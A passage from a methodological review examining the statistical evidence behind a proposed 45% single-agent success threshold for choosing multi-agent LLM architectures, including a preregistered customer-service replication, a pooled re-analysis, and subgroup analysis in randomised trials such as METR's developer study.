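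Kim and colleagues recognise the problem with counting rows and recalculate their standard errors with configurations grouped by benchmark. For a regression with one predictor x, measured from its average, the ordinary squared standard error comes from adding up the squares of the individual prediction errors. The cluster-robust version is

Σ_b (Σ_i x_i e_i)² / (Σ x_i²)²

Here e_i is the prediction error for configuration i, the inner sum in the numerator covers the configurations on benchmark b, and the outer sum covers the benchmarks. The numerator adds the errors within each benchmark before squaring the total, so if the equation overestimates nearly every configuration on PlanCraft, the 45 errors accumulate instead of being treated as independent.

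Clustering made some standard errors up to 2.9 times as large. The table shows its effect on the main terms and the result of Holm's correction for testing 19 coefficients.

| Term | Ordinary p | Clustered p | Passes Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent success | 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Error amplification × single-agent success | 0.022 | 0.030 | No |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 | Yes |
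| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | Yes |
| Model capability | 0.008 | 0.059 | No |
| Single-agent success × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | No |

The last row shows b₂, the interaction that produces the threshold, which fails both checks. It narrowly misses Holm's limit, but its clustered p-value is twice the conventional 0.05 cutoff. When the 95% interval for b₂ includes zero, Fieller's method cannot give a finite interval for the threshold.

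The first version's strongest finding, an interaction between efficiency and tools, also lost statistical significance. The first version called it the dominant effect and reported a p-value below 0.001 and an interval from −0.432 to −0.228. After clustering on six benchmarks, the p-value is 0.205, and the revised paper describes the interaction as a directional pattern.

Even the clustered p-values are probably too small. Kim and colleagues call clustered errors from so few benchmarks conservative, but such errors are usually too small, because six totals give a poor estimate of how much benchmarks vary. In the simplest case, testing an average over six benchmarks, the correct cutoff is 2.57 standard errors. Using the familiar 1.96 gives false positives 11% of the time instead of 5%. The rate is usually even higher for regressions with many terms and unequal clusters.

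If the reported p-values assume a normal distribution, allowing for six clusters in this simple way would raise the p-value for single-agent success from 0.004 to about 0.035, and the one for error amplification from 0.030 to about 0.08.

The two checks were applied separately. The Holm correction used the ordinary p-values, so it accounted for the 19 tests but treated the 260 configurations as independent. If 0.004 is the smallest clustered p-value, Holm's method multiplies it by 19 to give 0.076, so no term would pass the two checks combined.

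The count of 19 tests may also be too low. The first version describes its nine interaction terms as "each motivated by observed patterns". If those patterns were in the same data, the choice of terms depended on the data (the "garden of forking paths"), and correcting for 19 tests is not enough.

### Whether the surviving term supports the rule

Kim and colleagues say their most robust effect is capability saturation, the idea that extra agents stop helping once a single agent is good enough. They say the 45% finding passes both checks and cite p-values of 0.004 and 0.018, but those p-values are for single-agent success on its own, in the first row of the table.

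That term measures whether configurations do better on tasks where a single agent does better. They do, because some tasks are easier for all configurations. Part of the relation is also built in, because the single-agent results used as the predictor are among the 260 results that the regression predicts.

A tiny p-value for single-agent success doesn't show when to add agents. Suppose a team of agents always scored exactly 5 points more than one agent. Single-agent success would then predict the team's success perfectly, with a tiny p-value, but the team would be better at every level, so there would be no threshold where adding agents stopped helping. In the equation, the term for single-agent success has the same value for one agent as for four, so it cancels out when we subtract one prediction from the other. Only b₁, b₂ and the other terms that change with the architecture remain.

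One of those other terms, the interaction between error amplification and single-agent success, gives the rule some support. It remains significant after clustering. Error amplification is 1 by definition for a single agent and higher in every multi-agent architecture (4.4 for centralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents), so the term allows the effect of adding agents to change with single-agent success. But the term is not significant after Holm's correction, and the formula for the 45% threshold omits it. Including it would give each architecture its own threshold.

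The experiment seems to have found a plausible interaction but measured it too imprecisely to set a cutoff. A single agent that already succeeds 90% of the time leaves a team little room to improve, so the gain from using a team almost inevitably shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises. The data provide much less evidence about where that gain reaches zero.

### A second threshold in the same data

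The revised paper also proposes a threshold for task complexity. It scores each benchmark from 0 to 1 and says that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. Finance-Agent scores 0.407, Terminal-Bench 0.414 and PlanCraft 0.419. Finance-Agent had the largest gain in the experiment and PlanCraft the largest loss, but their complexity scores differ by only 0.012, and Finance-Agent's score is above the threshold, where teams are supposed to hurt.

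The score is also circular, because one of its three components is how much performance fell when Kim and colleagues added agents, and they calibrated the final score against the observed results. It therefore can't provide independent evidence of when teams fail, and a developer with a new task can't calculate it without first running the comparison that the rule is supposed to replace. The paper's first version gives the same values for its four benchmarks but describes them as standardised counts of reasoning steps.

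### Held-out configurations and held-out benchmarks

Kim and colleagues claim that the equation picks the best architecture 87% of the time, based on cross-validation in which they held out a fifth of the configurations at a time.

This procedure holds out individual configurations, so every benchmark still appears in the fitting data. Before the equation is used to predict how GPT-5 will do in a centralised team on the finance tasks, it has been fitted to about 36 of the 45 finance configurations, including other models in centralised teams. The fit can reflect that centralised teams do well on finance tasks without reflecting anything that applies to a new kind of work.

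The first version compares the 87% with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that uses capability alone. A tougher comparison would be a lookup table that picks whichever architecture did best on the same benchmark with other models. Only an advantage over that table would suggest the equation had captured something more general.

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google blog post about the first version, Kim and Liu (2026) describe the result as choosing the best architecture for 87% of "unseen tasks". Most readers would take that to mean kinds of task absent from the experiment. The journal version describes its equation as a framework for choosing an architecture within a domain, which fits the evidence better.

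Testing whether the equation works on a new kind of task requires fitting it to all but one benchmark and predicting the results on the one left out. The first version reports an R² of 0.89 for this test. That is hard to believe, because the same equation had an R² of only 0.589 on the data used to fit it, and predictions for an unfamiliar benchmark should normally be worse. The revised paper gives no figure for the test. It says the test shows how hard it is to predict absolute success rates across domains, but argues that the relative merits of the architectures still transfer.

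A separate test used three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark already in the data. The predictions of success were off by 7.7 points on average, and by 13.8 points for single agents. The equation predicted that the hybrid architecture would do best with all three models, but a centralised or decentralised team did best each time. It also predicted the same success rates for all three models. The best team beat the single agent by 14 points with each Gemini model, where the single agent scored 34% or 36%, but by only 3 points with GPT-5.2, where it scored 45%. Those gains fit the idea that teams help less when a single agent does well, but the equation did not predict them.

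### The 15 correct predictions out of 16

The best evidence for the 45% rule comes from the two added benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicts the effect of multi-agent coordination there in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs (94%). The first version of the paper published the 45% figure using only the other four benchmarks, so these results are a real test of that number, even though the revised regression also includes them.

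In this count, teams are considered helpful if the best of the four multi-agent architectures beats the single agent, which makes a predicted gain easy to confirm. If all five architectures had a true success rate of 25% and independent results on 20 tasks, the best of the four teams would still beat the single agent about 74% of the time. The single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 16 pairs, and the best team beat it in all nine, but most of those wins would be expected even if teams made no difference.

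The same choice makes a predicted lack of gain harder to confirm, which strengthens the other half of the result. The single agent scored 45% or more in seven pairs, and no team beat it in six of them. In the seventh, GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the decentralised team scored 70% and the single agent 65%, a difference of one task. Part of the rule's success here may be regression to the mean, since a single agent's score on 20 tasks can be high through luck that the teams didn't share.

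It is clearer to count each of the four architectures separately. A predicted gain counts as correct only if that architecture beat the single agent, and a prediction of no gain counts as correct if it didn't.

| Single agent's score | Benchmark | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | SWE-bench Verified | 11 of 12 |
| Below 45% | Terminal-Bench | 12 of 24 |
| 45% or above | SWE-bench Verified | 19 of 20 |
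| 45% or above | Terminal-Bench | 8 of 8 |

The overall proportion falls from 15 of 16 (94%) to 50 of 64 (78%). The rule recommended teams on Terminal-Bench, where they helped in 12 cases, made no difference in six and hurt in six. Averaged over models, three of the four multi-agent architectures did worse there than the single agent, although the single agent's average score of 31% is well below the threshold.

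These 64 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same single-agent scores and the same two sets of 20 tasks. The 95% interval for a score also often extends 20 points either side. For example, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent on SWE-bench Verified is 30% to 70%, so its true score could be on either side of the threshold.

The exact cutoff also affects the count. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly 45% as a single agent on Terminal-Bench, and every team did worse. The rule is right about this case if 45% counts as above the threshold. If the threshold is 47% to 49%, as the regression implies, the rule gets this case wrong and is right on 14 of 16. The published table also lists Gemini 3 Flash, which is not among the 16 pairs. It scored 80% and 60% alone on the two benchmarks, and no team beat it on either, so leaving it out did not make the rule look more accurate.

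### Publishing the rule as provisional

The paper's caveats became stronger in later versions. The first version calls its result "the first universal equation for agentic systems". The revised paper reports both kinds of standard error and treats findings about features that vary only between benchmarks as descriptive patterns. The journal version describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle.

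Kim and colleagues also warn that their benchmarks may not represent the full range of agent tasks, and that they used the same prompts without tuning them for each model. They chose 20 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench because those benchmarks are expensive to run. Models from different companies with the same general capability score also had quite different single-agent success rates, so that score is an unreliable guide across companies.

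There is still a good case for publishing such a rule, because developers have to choose an architecture now and many have assumed that more agents are better. That assumption can be badly wrong. Every multi-agent architecture in the experiment lost more than 20 points on PlanCraft, a result that does not depend on the threshold.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. In the paper's first version, a single agent achieved about 68 successes per million tokens (the units of text that developers pay for), if the printed figure of 67.7 "per 1K tokens" is a misprint for per million. The budget of 4,800 tokens per trial suggests a figure of about 100 per million at most. Whatever the unit, centralised teams achieved less than a third as many successes for the same tokens, and hybrids a fifth. A developer who wrongly keeps a single agent may lose some accuracy but saves money,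 so weaker evidence can justify the advice not to add agents when one already does well. This half of the rule also did best on the added benchmarks.

The advice to add agents when a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time needs more evidence, because following it costs several times as much and it did no better than chance on Terminal-Bench. If a developer's single agent succeeds 30% of the time, the experiment gives them a reason to test a team on a sample of the actual work before paying to use one for all of it.

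Publishing a specific number, along with the code and the results for every configuration, also lets other researchers test the rule on tasks not used to produce it.

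## The same rule tested on new tasks

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule unchanged on customer-service tasks, where an agent talks to a user as it works. In all six benchmarks behind the rule, the agent works without a user, and Kim and colleagues had listed customer-service benchmarks as untested. Yang and Shi preregistered their study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis in advance, and dated every later change in a public log.

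### Twelve cells from 7,950 conversations

The tasks come from τ²-bench, in which one language model plays a customer and the system under test has to help the customer while following a written company policy. The benchmark's three domains are airline, retail and telecom. The score depends mainly on whether the company's database, or in telecom the customer's device, ends up in the right state.

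Yang and Shi compared the benchmark's standard single agent with a centralised team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator plans and talks to the customer, a database agent looks up and changes records, and a policy advisor answers questions about the rules. They left out Kim and colleagues' other three architectures because each would have needed an adaptation that could itself explain the result. Independent agents, for example, would each need a separate conversation with the customer.

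Testing six models in three domains gave 18 cells. In each cell, both systems attempted the same 50 tasks three times. With supplementary checks, this came to about 7,950 conversations, but each cell provides only one data point on how the gain changes with single-agent success. Of the 18 cells, 16 ran as planned, 13 passed automatic checks for breakdowns such as truncated messages, and 12 entered the main analysis. The thirteenth was excluded because its model had no usable scores in the other two domains, which the analysis required.

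The table shows the single agent's success rate in each of the 13 cells, followed by the change in percentage points when the team did the work.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 43%, +3 | 68%, −23 | 33%, −13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75%, −17 | 76%, −28 | 77%, −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79%, −16 | 77%, −36 | 34%, −22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, −25 | 80%, −55 | 91%, −81 |
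| Qwen3.5 4B | not in the analysis | not in the analysis | 95%, −71 |

Yang and Shi decided beforehand how they would interpret the result. They would conclude that the rule transferred to customer service if the gain declined with capability and crossed zero near 45%, that it shifted if the gain crossed zero elsewhere, and that it disappeared if they detected no decline.

### Why a gain falls with its own baseline

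The obvious analysis, fitting a line to each cell's gain against the single agent's success rate, tends to give a downward slope even if the gain is unrelated to how good the single agent is. Yang and Shi prove this in four steps.

1. A cell's measured single-agent score is p + e, where p is the true success rate and e is luck.
2. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so the same luck enters the gain with a minus sign: gain = g + βp + u − e. Here β is the true slope, g is a constant and u is the luck in the team's score.
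3. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. If p, e and u are independent, the slope is (βσ²p − σ²e)/(σ²p + σ²e), where σ²p and σ²e are the variances of p and e.
4. If λ is the reliability of the single-agent score, σ²p/(σ²p + σ²e), the slope equals λβ − (1 − λ).

When the true slope β is zero, the fitted slope is therefore −(1 − λ), which is negative whenever the scores contain any luck.

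Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across cells, which is close to the spread in Yang and Shi's data. Each cell has 20 tasks, each run once, and success rates are near 50%. Then σ²p = 0.20² = 0.04 and σ²e = 0.5 × 0.5/20 = 0.0125, so λ = 0.04/0.0525 = 0.76 and the fitted slope is about −0.24. A cell where the single agent scores 10 points higher will appear to gain 2.4 points less from a team, even though teams help equally in every cell.

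The artefact can also create a threshold. If teams make no difference on average, the fitted line crosses zero at the average single-agent score, so teams would appear to help below that score and hurt above it.

The artefact is smaller when both systems attempt the same tasks, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises both scores. If half of the variance due to luck is shared in this way, the slope in the example shrinks to −0.12. Using more tasks also shrinks the slope, to −0.06 with 100 tasks per cell and no shared luck. In the invented team's data, the artefact contributes only about −0.04 to a fitted slope of −0.70.

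Kim and colleagues' regression predicts success rates instead of gains, but the same luck can affect it. For a single agent, the predictor and the outcome are the same score, so they include the same luck. A team's score doesn't include all of that luck, so the fitted relation is flatter for teams than for single agents, even where using a team has no effect on performance. This difference would appear in the regression as a negative interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents, which is the term that produces the 45% threshold. It is unclear how much of the published interaction comes from this, though three of the six benchmarks had 100 tasks, which limits the effect.

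The remedy is to measure the single agent's ability on runs that aren't used to calculate the gain. Yang and Shi used each model's average single-agent score in the other two domains. The luck in that score is unrelated to the luck in the gain, so the expected slope becomes λ′β, where λ′ is the reliability of the new measure, and is zero if β is zero. If β isn't zero, luck still shrinks the slope and can make it too small to detect.

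They checked the method by simulating 400 studies for each setting. Each study had 18 cells, with 50 tasks per cell and three runs of each task. The table shows how often the 95% interval for the slope was entirely below zero.

| Where the single-agent score comes from | True slope 0 | True slope −0.20 | True slope −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same runs as the gain | 20% | 99% | 100% |
| Separate runs of the same tasks | 7% | 80% | 97% |
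| The model's other two domains | 7% | 74% | 94% |

The first column gives the false-positive rates. Even 7% is too high, because a 95% interval should miss on a given side only 2.5% of the time. In the other columns, using the same runs looks more powerful partly because the artefact pushes every estimate downwards.

Using scores from other domains also changes what the analysis measures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded on 34% of telecom tasks but averaged 78% in the other two domains, so the analysis treats it as a capable agent in telecom. A developer applying the published rule would use the 34%, because the rule refers to success on the work in question. Scores from separate runs of the same tasks still measure that success and remove most of the artefact. In the real data, they gave an estimate of −0.44, similar to the −0.41 from the other domains.

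### Planned and achieved precision

According to the simulation, there was a 94% chance of detecting a slope of −0.30, meaning that the gain falls by 3 points for every 10-point rise in single-agent success. The slope in the real data was steeper, at −0.41, but its 95% interval runs from −1.51 to +0.68 (p = 0.43).

Power of 94% for a slope of −0.30 implies a standard error of roughly 0.09. The interval actually obtained implies a standard error of about 0.46, five times as large. With that standard error, an estimate had to be about −1.1 or steeper to be significant, and the power to detect a true slope of −0.30 was about 8%.

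Losing six of the 18 planned cells explains only a small part of the shortfall. The main reason is that the variance of the cells around the fitted line was 18.6 times what task sampling would produce. Yang and Shi say their simulation modelled only task-level noise. In the simulation, the true gains lay exactly on a straight line, so scatter came only from which tasks a cell contained and how each run turned out.

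Real cells differ for many other reasons. GPT-5 mini on telecom tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on retail tasks both had a single-agent success rate of 77%, but the team scored 11 points lower than the single agent in one cell and 36 points lower in the other. A straight line that predicts the drop from single-agent success alone can't fit both results.

The study needed more cells rather than more conversations in each cell. If sampling of tasks and runs accounts for only 1/18.6 of the variance, or about 5%, unlimited tasks and runs in the same 12 cells would have narrowed the interval by about 3%. If new cells scattered as widely and covered a similar range of ability, 80% power to detect a slope of −0.30 would take more than 200 cells. Those cells would also have to come from many domains.

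A team planning a study can guard against this by including variation between cells in its simulation. A pilot with two or three cells gives only a crude estimate of that variation, but assuming it is zero is almost certainly wrong. Yang and Shi could estimate from their pilot data how much tasks varied within a cell, but they had no comparable figure for how much gains varied between cells.

By the plan's wording, the failure to detect a decline means that the rule "disappears" in customer service. According to the plan, a null result would also show that any slope was shallower than 0.20. Yang and Shi correctly withdraw this second claim, because the interval includes slopes several times steeper. The result is almost no evidence about the slope in either direction, since it is compatible with no relation between capability and gain, with the decline that the rule requires, and with a moderate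 increase.

### What the losses settle

The same data are much more informative about the average gain than about its slope. The weighted average gain over the 12 cells in the main analysis is −28 points, with an interval from −44 to −12. Of the 13 cells that passed the automatic checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12, each with an interval for the gain entirely below zero, and about the same in the other. Under the study's conditions, this team was clearly worse on average.

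The average doesn't show what happens where the single agent is weak. For a model that scores 45% in its other domains, the fitted gain is −19 points, but the interval runs from −46 to +8. The best evidence about weak agents comes directly from the cells where the single agent did badly.

Yang and Shi checked the rule's predictions in the 12 cells where the single agent's interval was entirely above or entirely below 45%. This set differs slightly from the 12 cells of the main analysis: it includes Qwen3.5 4B on telecom and leaves out GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, whose interval includes 45%. The rule predicted the sign of the gain correctly in 10 of the 12 cells, which is better than chance (p = 0.039).

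Always keeping a single agent is a better baseline than coin-tossing, and it would have been right in all 12 cells. The rule was right in ten, all of them above the 45% threshold, where it also recommends a single agent. It recommended a team in only two cells, telecom with GPT-5 nano and telecom with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the team lost 13 points in one and 22 in the other.

Those two misses are probably not due to luck in the choice of tasks, since the intervals run from −21 to −6 and from −31 to −13. But both cells are in telecom, so they may reflect one peculiarity of that domain. Telecom is the only one of the three domains where the customer also has tools and acts on the device, so the agent doesn't control everything that happens. The original plan called for at least three cells below 45%, but the models scored too high to produce that many.

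The results continue a pattern from the benchmarks Kim and colleagues added. The advice to keep a single agent that already does well held up again, but the advice to add agents when it does badly failed. That second piece of advice had already done no better than chance on Terminal-Bench.

### How surprising 15 matches out of 16 would be

Yang and Shi also simulated the earlier check in which the 45% rule matched 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs, using 20 tasks and one run per pair. If the gain really declined with a slope of −0.30, the rule would match the sign of the gain in 74% of pairs on average, and only 4% of such studies would reach 15 of 16. With no decline, the average would be 60%, and about 1% of studies would reach 15.

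Without a decline, the average is above 50% because luck that raises a single agent's score above 45% also makes the team look worse by comparison.

Fifteen matches are about four times as likely with the decline as without it, so the original result still supports the rule. But it would be a lucky result even if the rule were true, and a new set of 16 pairs would probably produce fewer matches. A steeper decline would make 15 matches more likely, and counting only the best of four architectures, as Kim and colleagues did, might do the same.

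### One gain among many comparisons

The results can depend on which language model plays the customer. Most of the study used GPT-5.2, but Yang and Shi repeated three airline cells with the benchmark's default, GPT-4.1. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, the single agent's success rate fell from 43% to 37%, and the team now did 10 points better than the single agent, with an interval from +1 to +19. In the other two cells, the team still did worse, by 19 and 29 points.

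The rule predicts a gain here, so a supporter of the rule could reasonably cite this one. But it is one result among many, and Yang and Shi did not correct it for multiple comparisons. Its interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which would rise to about 0.09 after correcting only for the three cells they repeated with GPT-4.1. The gain was 3 points with one simulated customer and 10 with the other, but the interval for the difference runs from −3 to +18, so the data don't establish that the choice of customer affected the gain.

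Gaps of this size on τ²-bench can disappear in repeat runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, compared multi-agent configurations on the retail tasks with two sets of 100 results each. Two configurations differed by 18 points in one set, but the gap did not reappear in the other. When they pooled the sets, the largest gap was 7.5 points (interval −1 to +15), and no difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction. They withdrew an earlier noise estimate because it was based on a single set.

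Another apparent gain in Yang and Shi's study depends on how one counts crashes. A collaborator had run Qwen3.5 4B on the airline tasks, using different software for the single agent and the team. The single agent crashed in 69 of its 144 usable conversations. Counting those as failures gives it a success rate of 40% and the team a gain of 16 points (interval +5 to +28), as the rule predicts. Leaving them out gives it a rate of 70% and the team a loss of 7 points (interval −20 to +5), which also fits the rule. Both choices are defensible, and Yang and Shi knew the pass rates before they paired the runs. They reported both versions and kept the cell out of every analysis.

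The crashes and the simulated customers both illustrate a practical problem with any rule based on a success rate. The rate depends on the whole test set-up, so changing the set-up can move it across the threshold. Yang and Shi cite an earlier study of retail tasks in which the same agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76% when the researchers changed only the model playing the customer.

### One team, a token ceiling and a failed check

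The study's main weakness is that it tested only one kind of team, a centralised one. Where that team lost below 45%, another architecture might still have gained. The ten correct predictions above 45% were also easier to get than they would have been against the best of four architectures.

The team also had a limit on how many tokens it could write. Yang and Shi first ran the single agent without a limit, found the token count that three-quarters of its conversations stayed within, and gave the team four times that count. A limit like this is reasonable for a developer who pays by the token, but the team hit it in 666 of its 1,950 conversations in the 13 cells. Those conversations account for 22 of the 30.5 points that the team lost on average.

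That split doesn't show how much the limit reduced performance, because the conversations that reached the limit may have been harder. Removing the limit is a better test, and Yang and Shi did this in the three cells with the weakest single agents.

| Cell | Gain with the limit | Gain without the limit | Tokens without the limit, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | −22 | +1 (−9 to +9) | 5.5 times |
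| GPT-5 nano, telecom | −13 | −10 (−19 to −2) | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | +3 | +1 (−7 to +10) | 2.7 times |

Removing the limit did not produce a gain in either of the two cells where the rule predicted one. The team matched the single agent in one and still scored lower in the other, so the limit explains much of the size of the losses. Yang and Shi did not remove it in the cells with strong single agents, where the losses were largest and the team reached the limit most often. The average of −28 points therefore applies only to teams with this limit.

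The team also failed one of the study's own validity checks. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the plan required the database agent to carry out the order exactly as written at least 90% of the time. It did so only 25% of the time, and no more than 41% of the time in any cell. This was due to a design fault. Only the database agent had the tool definitions, so the orchestrator had to write its orders without seeing them. As a result, 13% of its orders named a tool that did not exist, and 19% used the wrong names for the tool's inputs.

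The preregistered plan required a repair and a new run after such a failure. Yang and Shi built the repair after seeing the results and tried it in 15 conversations, where the share of orders carried out as written rose to 72% (13 of 18). They did not repeat the main study. They report this departure from the plan, but preregistration can't make up for the missing run. The study therefore leaves open whether a well-built team would help weak agents.

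A further comparison shows that the token limit and the extra planning were not enough to cause the losses by themselves. Yang and Shi built a single agent with a similar cycle of planning and review, gave it the same limit as the team, and ran it in the three cells with weak agents. In the Gemini telecom cell, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard agent and 12% for the team. It beat the team by 8 points in the GPT-5 nano telecom cell and tied with it in the airline cell. However, the new agent could see the tool definitions and the team's orchestrator could not, so the two telecom results could reflect either that difference or the division of labour.

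Yang and Shi conclude that a single agent should be the default for serving customers until a team shows a benefit in that setting at comparable cost. This advice is sound because the team cost between 1.4 and 3.1 times as much per cell. It rests as much on the lack of evidence that teams help as on the teams' losses, so the design fault weakens it less than it weakens the case against the 45% rule.

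### A search for a break at 45% in earlier studies

Another way to test the rule is to use comparisons that other researchers have published. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, took 235 multi-agent configurations from four studies and split them at a single-agent accuracy of 45%. The table shows the average difference between the multi-agent system and the single agent in percentage points, with the number of configurations in brackets.

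| Study | Below 45% | 45% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela: questions that need several steps of reasoning | −0.4 (70) | −1.4 (26) |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues: mostly automatically designed teams | −0.3 (54) | −1.1 (53) |
| Kim and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench | +5.6 (9) | −13.9 (9) |
| Choi and colleagues: debate between five agents | +11.2 (2) | +3.4 (12) |

Only Kim and colleagues' results change sign at 45%. These results come from centralised teams on the same two benchmarks that supplied the 15 matches, so they add no new support for the rule. In the two largest groups, which make up 203 of the 235 configurations, teams did about as well as a single agent on both sides of the threshold.

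The gains in the debate study may come from extra attempts at each question. Five debating agents averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt, but a simple vote among five separate attempts reached 74.7%. The apparent benefit of a team below a threshold therefore depends on whether the single agent gets one attempt or as many as the team.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then looked for a break by fitting separate lines below and above 45%. The analysis used log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], instead of percentages, because differences in percentage points shrink as success rates approach 0 or 100%. The slopes were −0.06 below the threshold and −0.03 above it, a difference of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.17, so the pooled data show no sign of a break.

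Yang and Shi's coupling problem arises here too, since the single agent's score is both the predictor and part of the outcome. If a team's log odds rose exactly in step with the single agent's, the slope of the difference would be 1 − 1 = 0. Luck in the single agent's score lowers the first 1 and makes the slope negative. In Kim and colleagues' data, the slope below 45% was −1.04, about what would be expected if the team's score were unrelated to the single agent's measured score. With nine configurations and 20 tasks in each, that could easily happen by chance. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, the subtracted 1 cancels out when one compares the slopes above and below 45%. The effect of luck cancels fully only if the scores are equally reliable on both sides.

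The pooled result is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks. The interval for the change in slope runs from about −0.30 to +0.36. A change of −0.30 at the threshold would lower a team's performance by about 8 points when the single agent reached 75%, which would matter to anyone choosing between the two. The true uncertainty is larger, because the standard errors treat configurations that share a study and a baseline as independent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran the analysis after extracting the data, so it is exploratory.

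More importantly, the 45% rule doesn't require a break at the threshold, because in Kim and colleagues' equation the benefit of adding agents declines along a straight line. The pooled slopes are more relevant, and both are close to zero even though chance would tend to make them negative. Together, these four studies give little sign that teams help less as single agents improve.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes that any threshold depends on the kind of task and on which resources the comparison holds equal. The data fit that conclusion, but the two influences can't be separated because each study used different tasks and matched resources differently. A direct test would run the same teams on many kinds of task, with many items in each and single-agent success rates spread evenly from low to high.

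## Randomised trials: subgroup findings and what happened to them

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients get a drug, or which tasks a developer may do with AI. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in the treatment, so a trial gives a more trustworthy estimate of the average effect than a comparison between studies that used different tasks.

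A deployment rule drawn from a trial is a subgroup claim, for example that a drug works only in patients without coronary disease, or that AI helps only developers who have practised with it. Randomisation supports these claims less well than claims about the average effect, because the trial does not assign traits such as experience at random. Experienced developers may also work on older projects or harder problems, and any of these differences could explain why AI affects them differently.

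### Comparing two subgroups

Suppose the team with the planning tool runs a much larger randomised experiment and estimates the gain separately for tasks with short and long instructions.

| Tasks | Gain (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | +12 | 5 | 0.016 |
| Long instructions | +5 | 5 | 0.32 |

The team might conclude that the tool works only when instructions are short. But that claim is about the difference between the two gains, which has its own standard error. With gains d₁ and d₂ and standard errors s₁ and s₂, the interaction test is

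z = (d₁ − d₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²) = 7/√50 = 0.99

This gives a p-value of 0.32. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +21 points, so the tool might even help more with long instructions.

It is also a mistake to conclude that two gains don't differ because neither is significant. If the gains were +10 and −10 points, each with a standard error of 6, neither would be significant (p = 0.10), but their difference would be (p = 0.02).

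A split like the one in the table is common even when a tool helps equally everywhere. If an experiment has 80% power to detect the overall gain and its tasks are divided into two equal halves, each half has only about 51% power. So in about half of such experiments, exactly one of the two results will be significant.

An interaction test avoids this mistake but needs far more data. With two equal subgroups, its standard error is twice that of the overall effect, so it needs four times as many tasks for the same precision. This is why the hypothetical team's requirement rose from 32 tasks to 126.

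Unequal subgroups need even more tasks. If one subgroup holds a share f of the tasks, the factor is 1/[f(1 − f)], which is 4 for a half, 6.25 for a fifth and about 11 for a tenth.

A trial with 80% power to detect its overall effect has only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size, and 11% power to detect an interaction half that size. A non-significant interaction in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that everyone responds alike.

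### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 to test whether AI made experienced programmers faster. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

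Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

The estimate comes from the regression

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the researchers allowed AI and 0 if they didn't, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Because tasks differ so much in length, including the forecast reduces the noise. It also corrects for chance in the random assignment, which gave the AI group slightly harder tasks. A simple ratio of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown.

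The 246 tasks are the units for a claim about these 16 developers, since the researchers randomised tasks. If the claim is about experienced developers in general, the units are the 16 people. Becker and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this. Clustering the errors by developer gave similar intervals, and resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. None of these methods can correct for the developers being volunteers.

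Becker and colleagues used interviews, screen recordings and subgroups to examine 21 factors that might explain the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably didn't, and they couldn't tell for the other ten. They warn that the trial lacks the statistical power for multiple comparisons between subsets, and they call the analysis speculative.

To test whether the effect of AI depends on a subgroup feature X, such as previous experience with Cursor, the researchers add the terms β₂X and β₃(AI × X) to the regression and test β₃. The confidence interval for the overall effect implies a standard error of about 0.079 on the logarithmic scale, so with two equal subgroups the standard error of β₃ would be about 0.158. The trial would have 80% power only if the true difference between the subgroups were as large as that between a 5% reduction in time and a 48% increase.

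Some of the subgroup results are still worth following up. Becker and colleagues report moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on familiar kinds of task. They split a five-point familiarity scale between 3 and 4 because that gave groups of roughly equal size, which is much safer than searching for the split with the largest difference. However, they collected the ratings for only the later half of the tasks.

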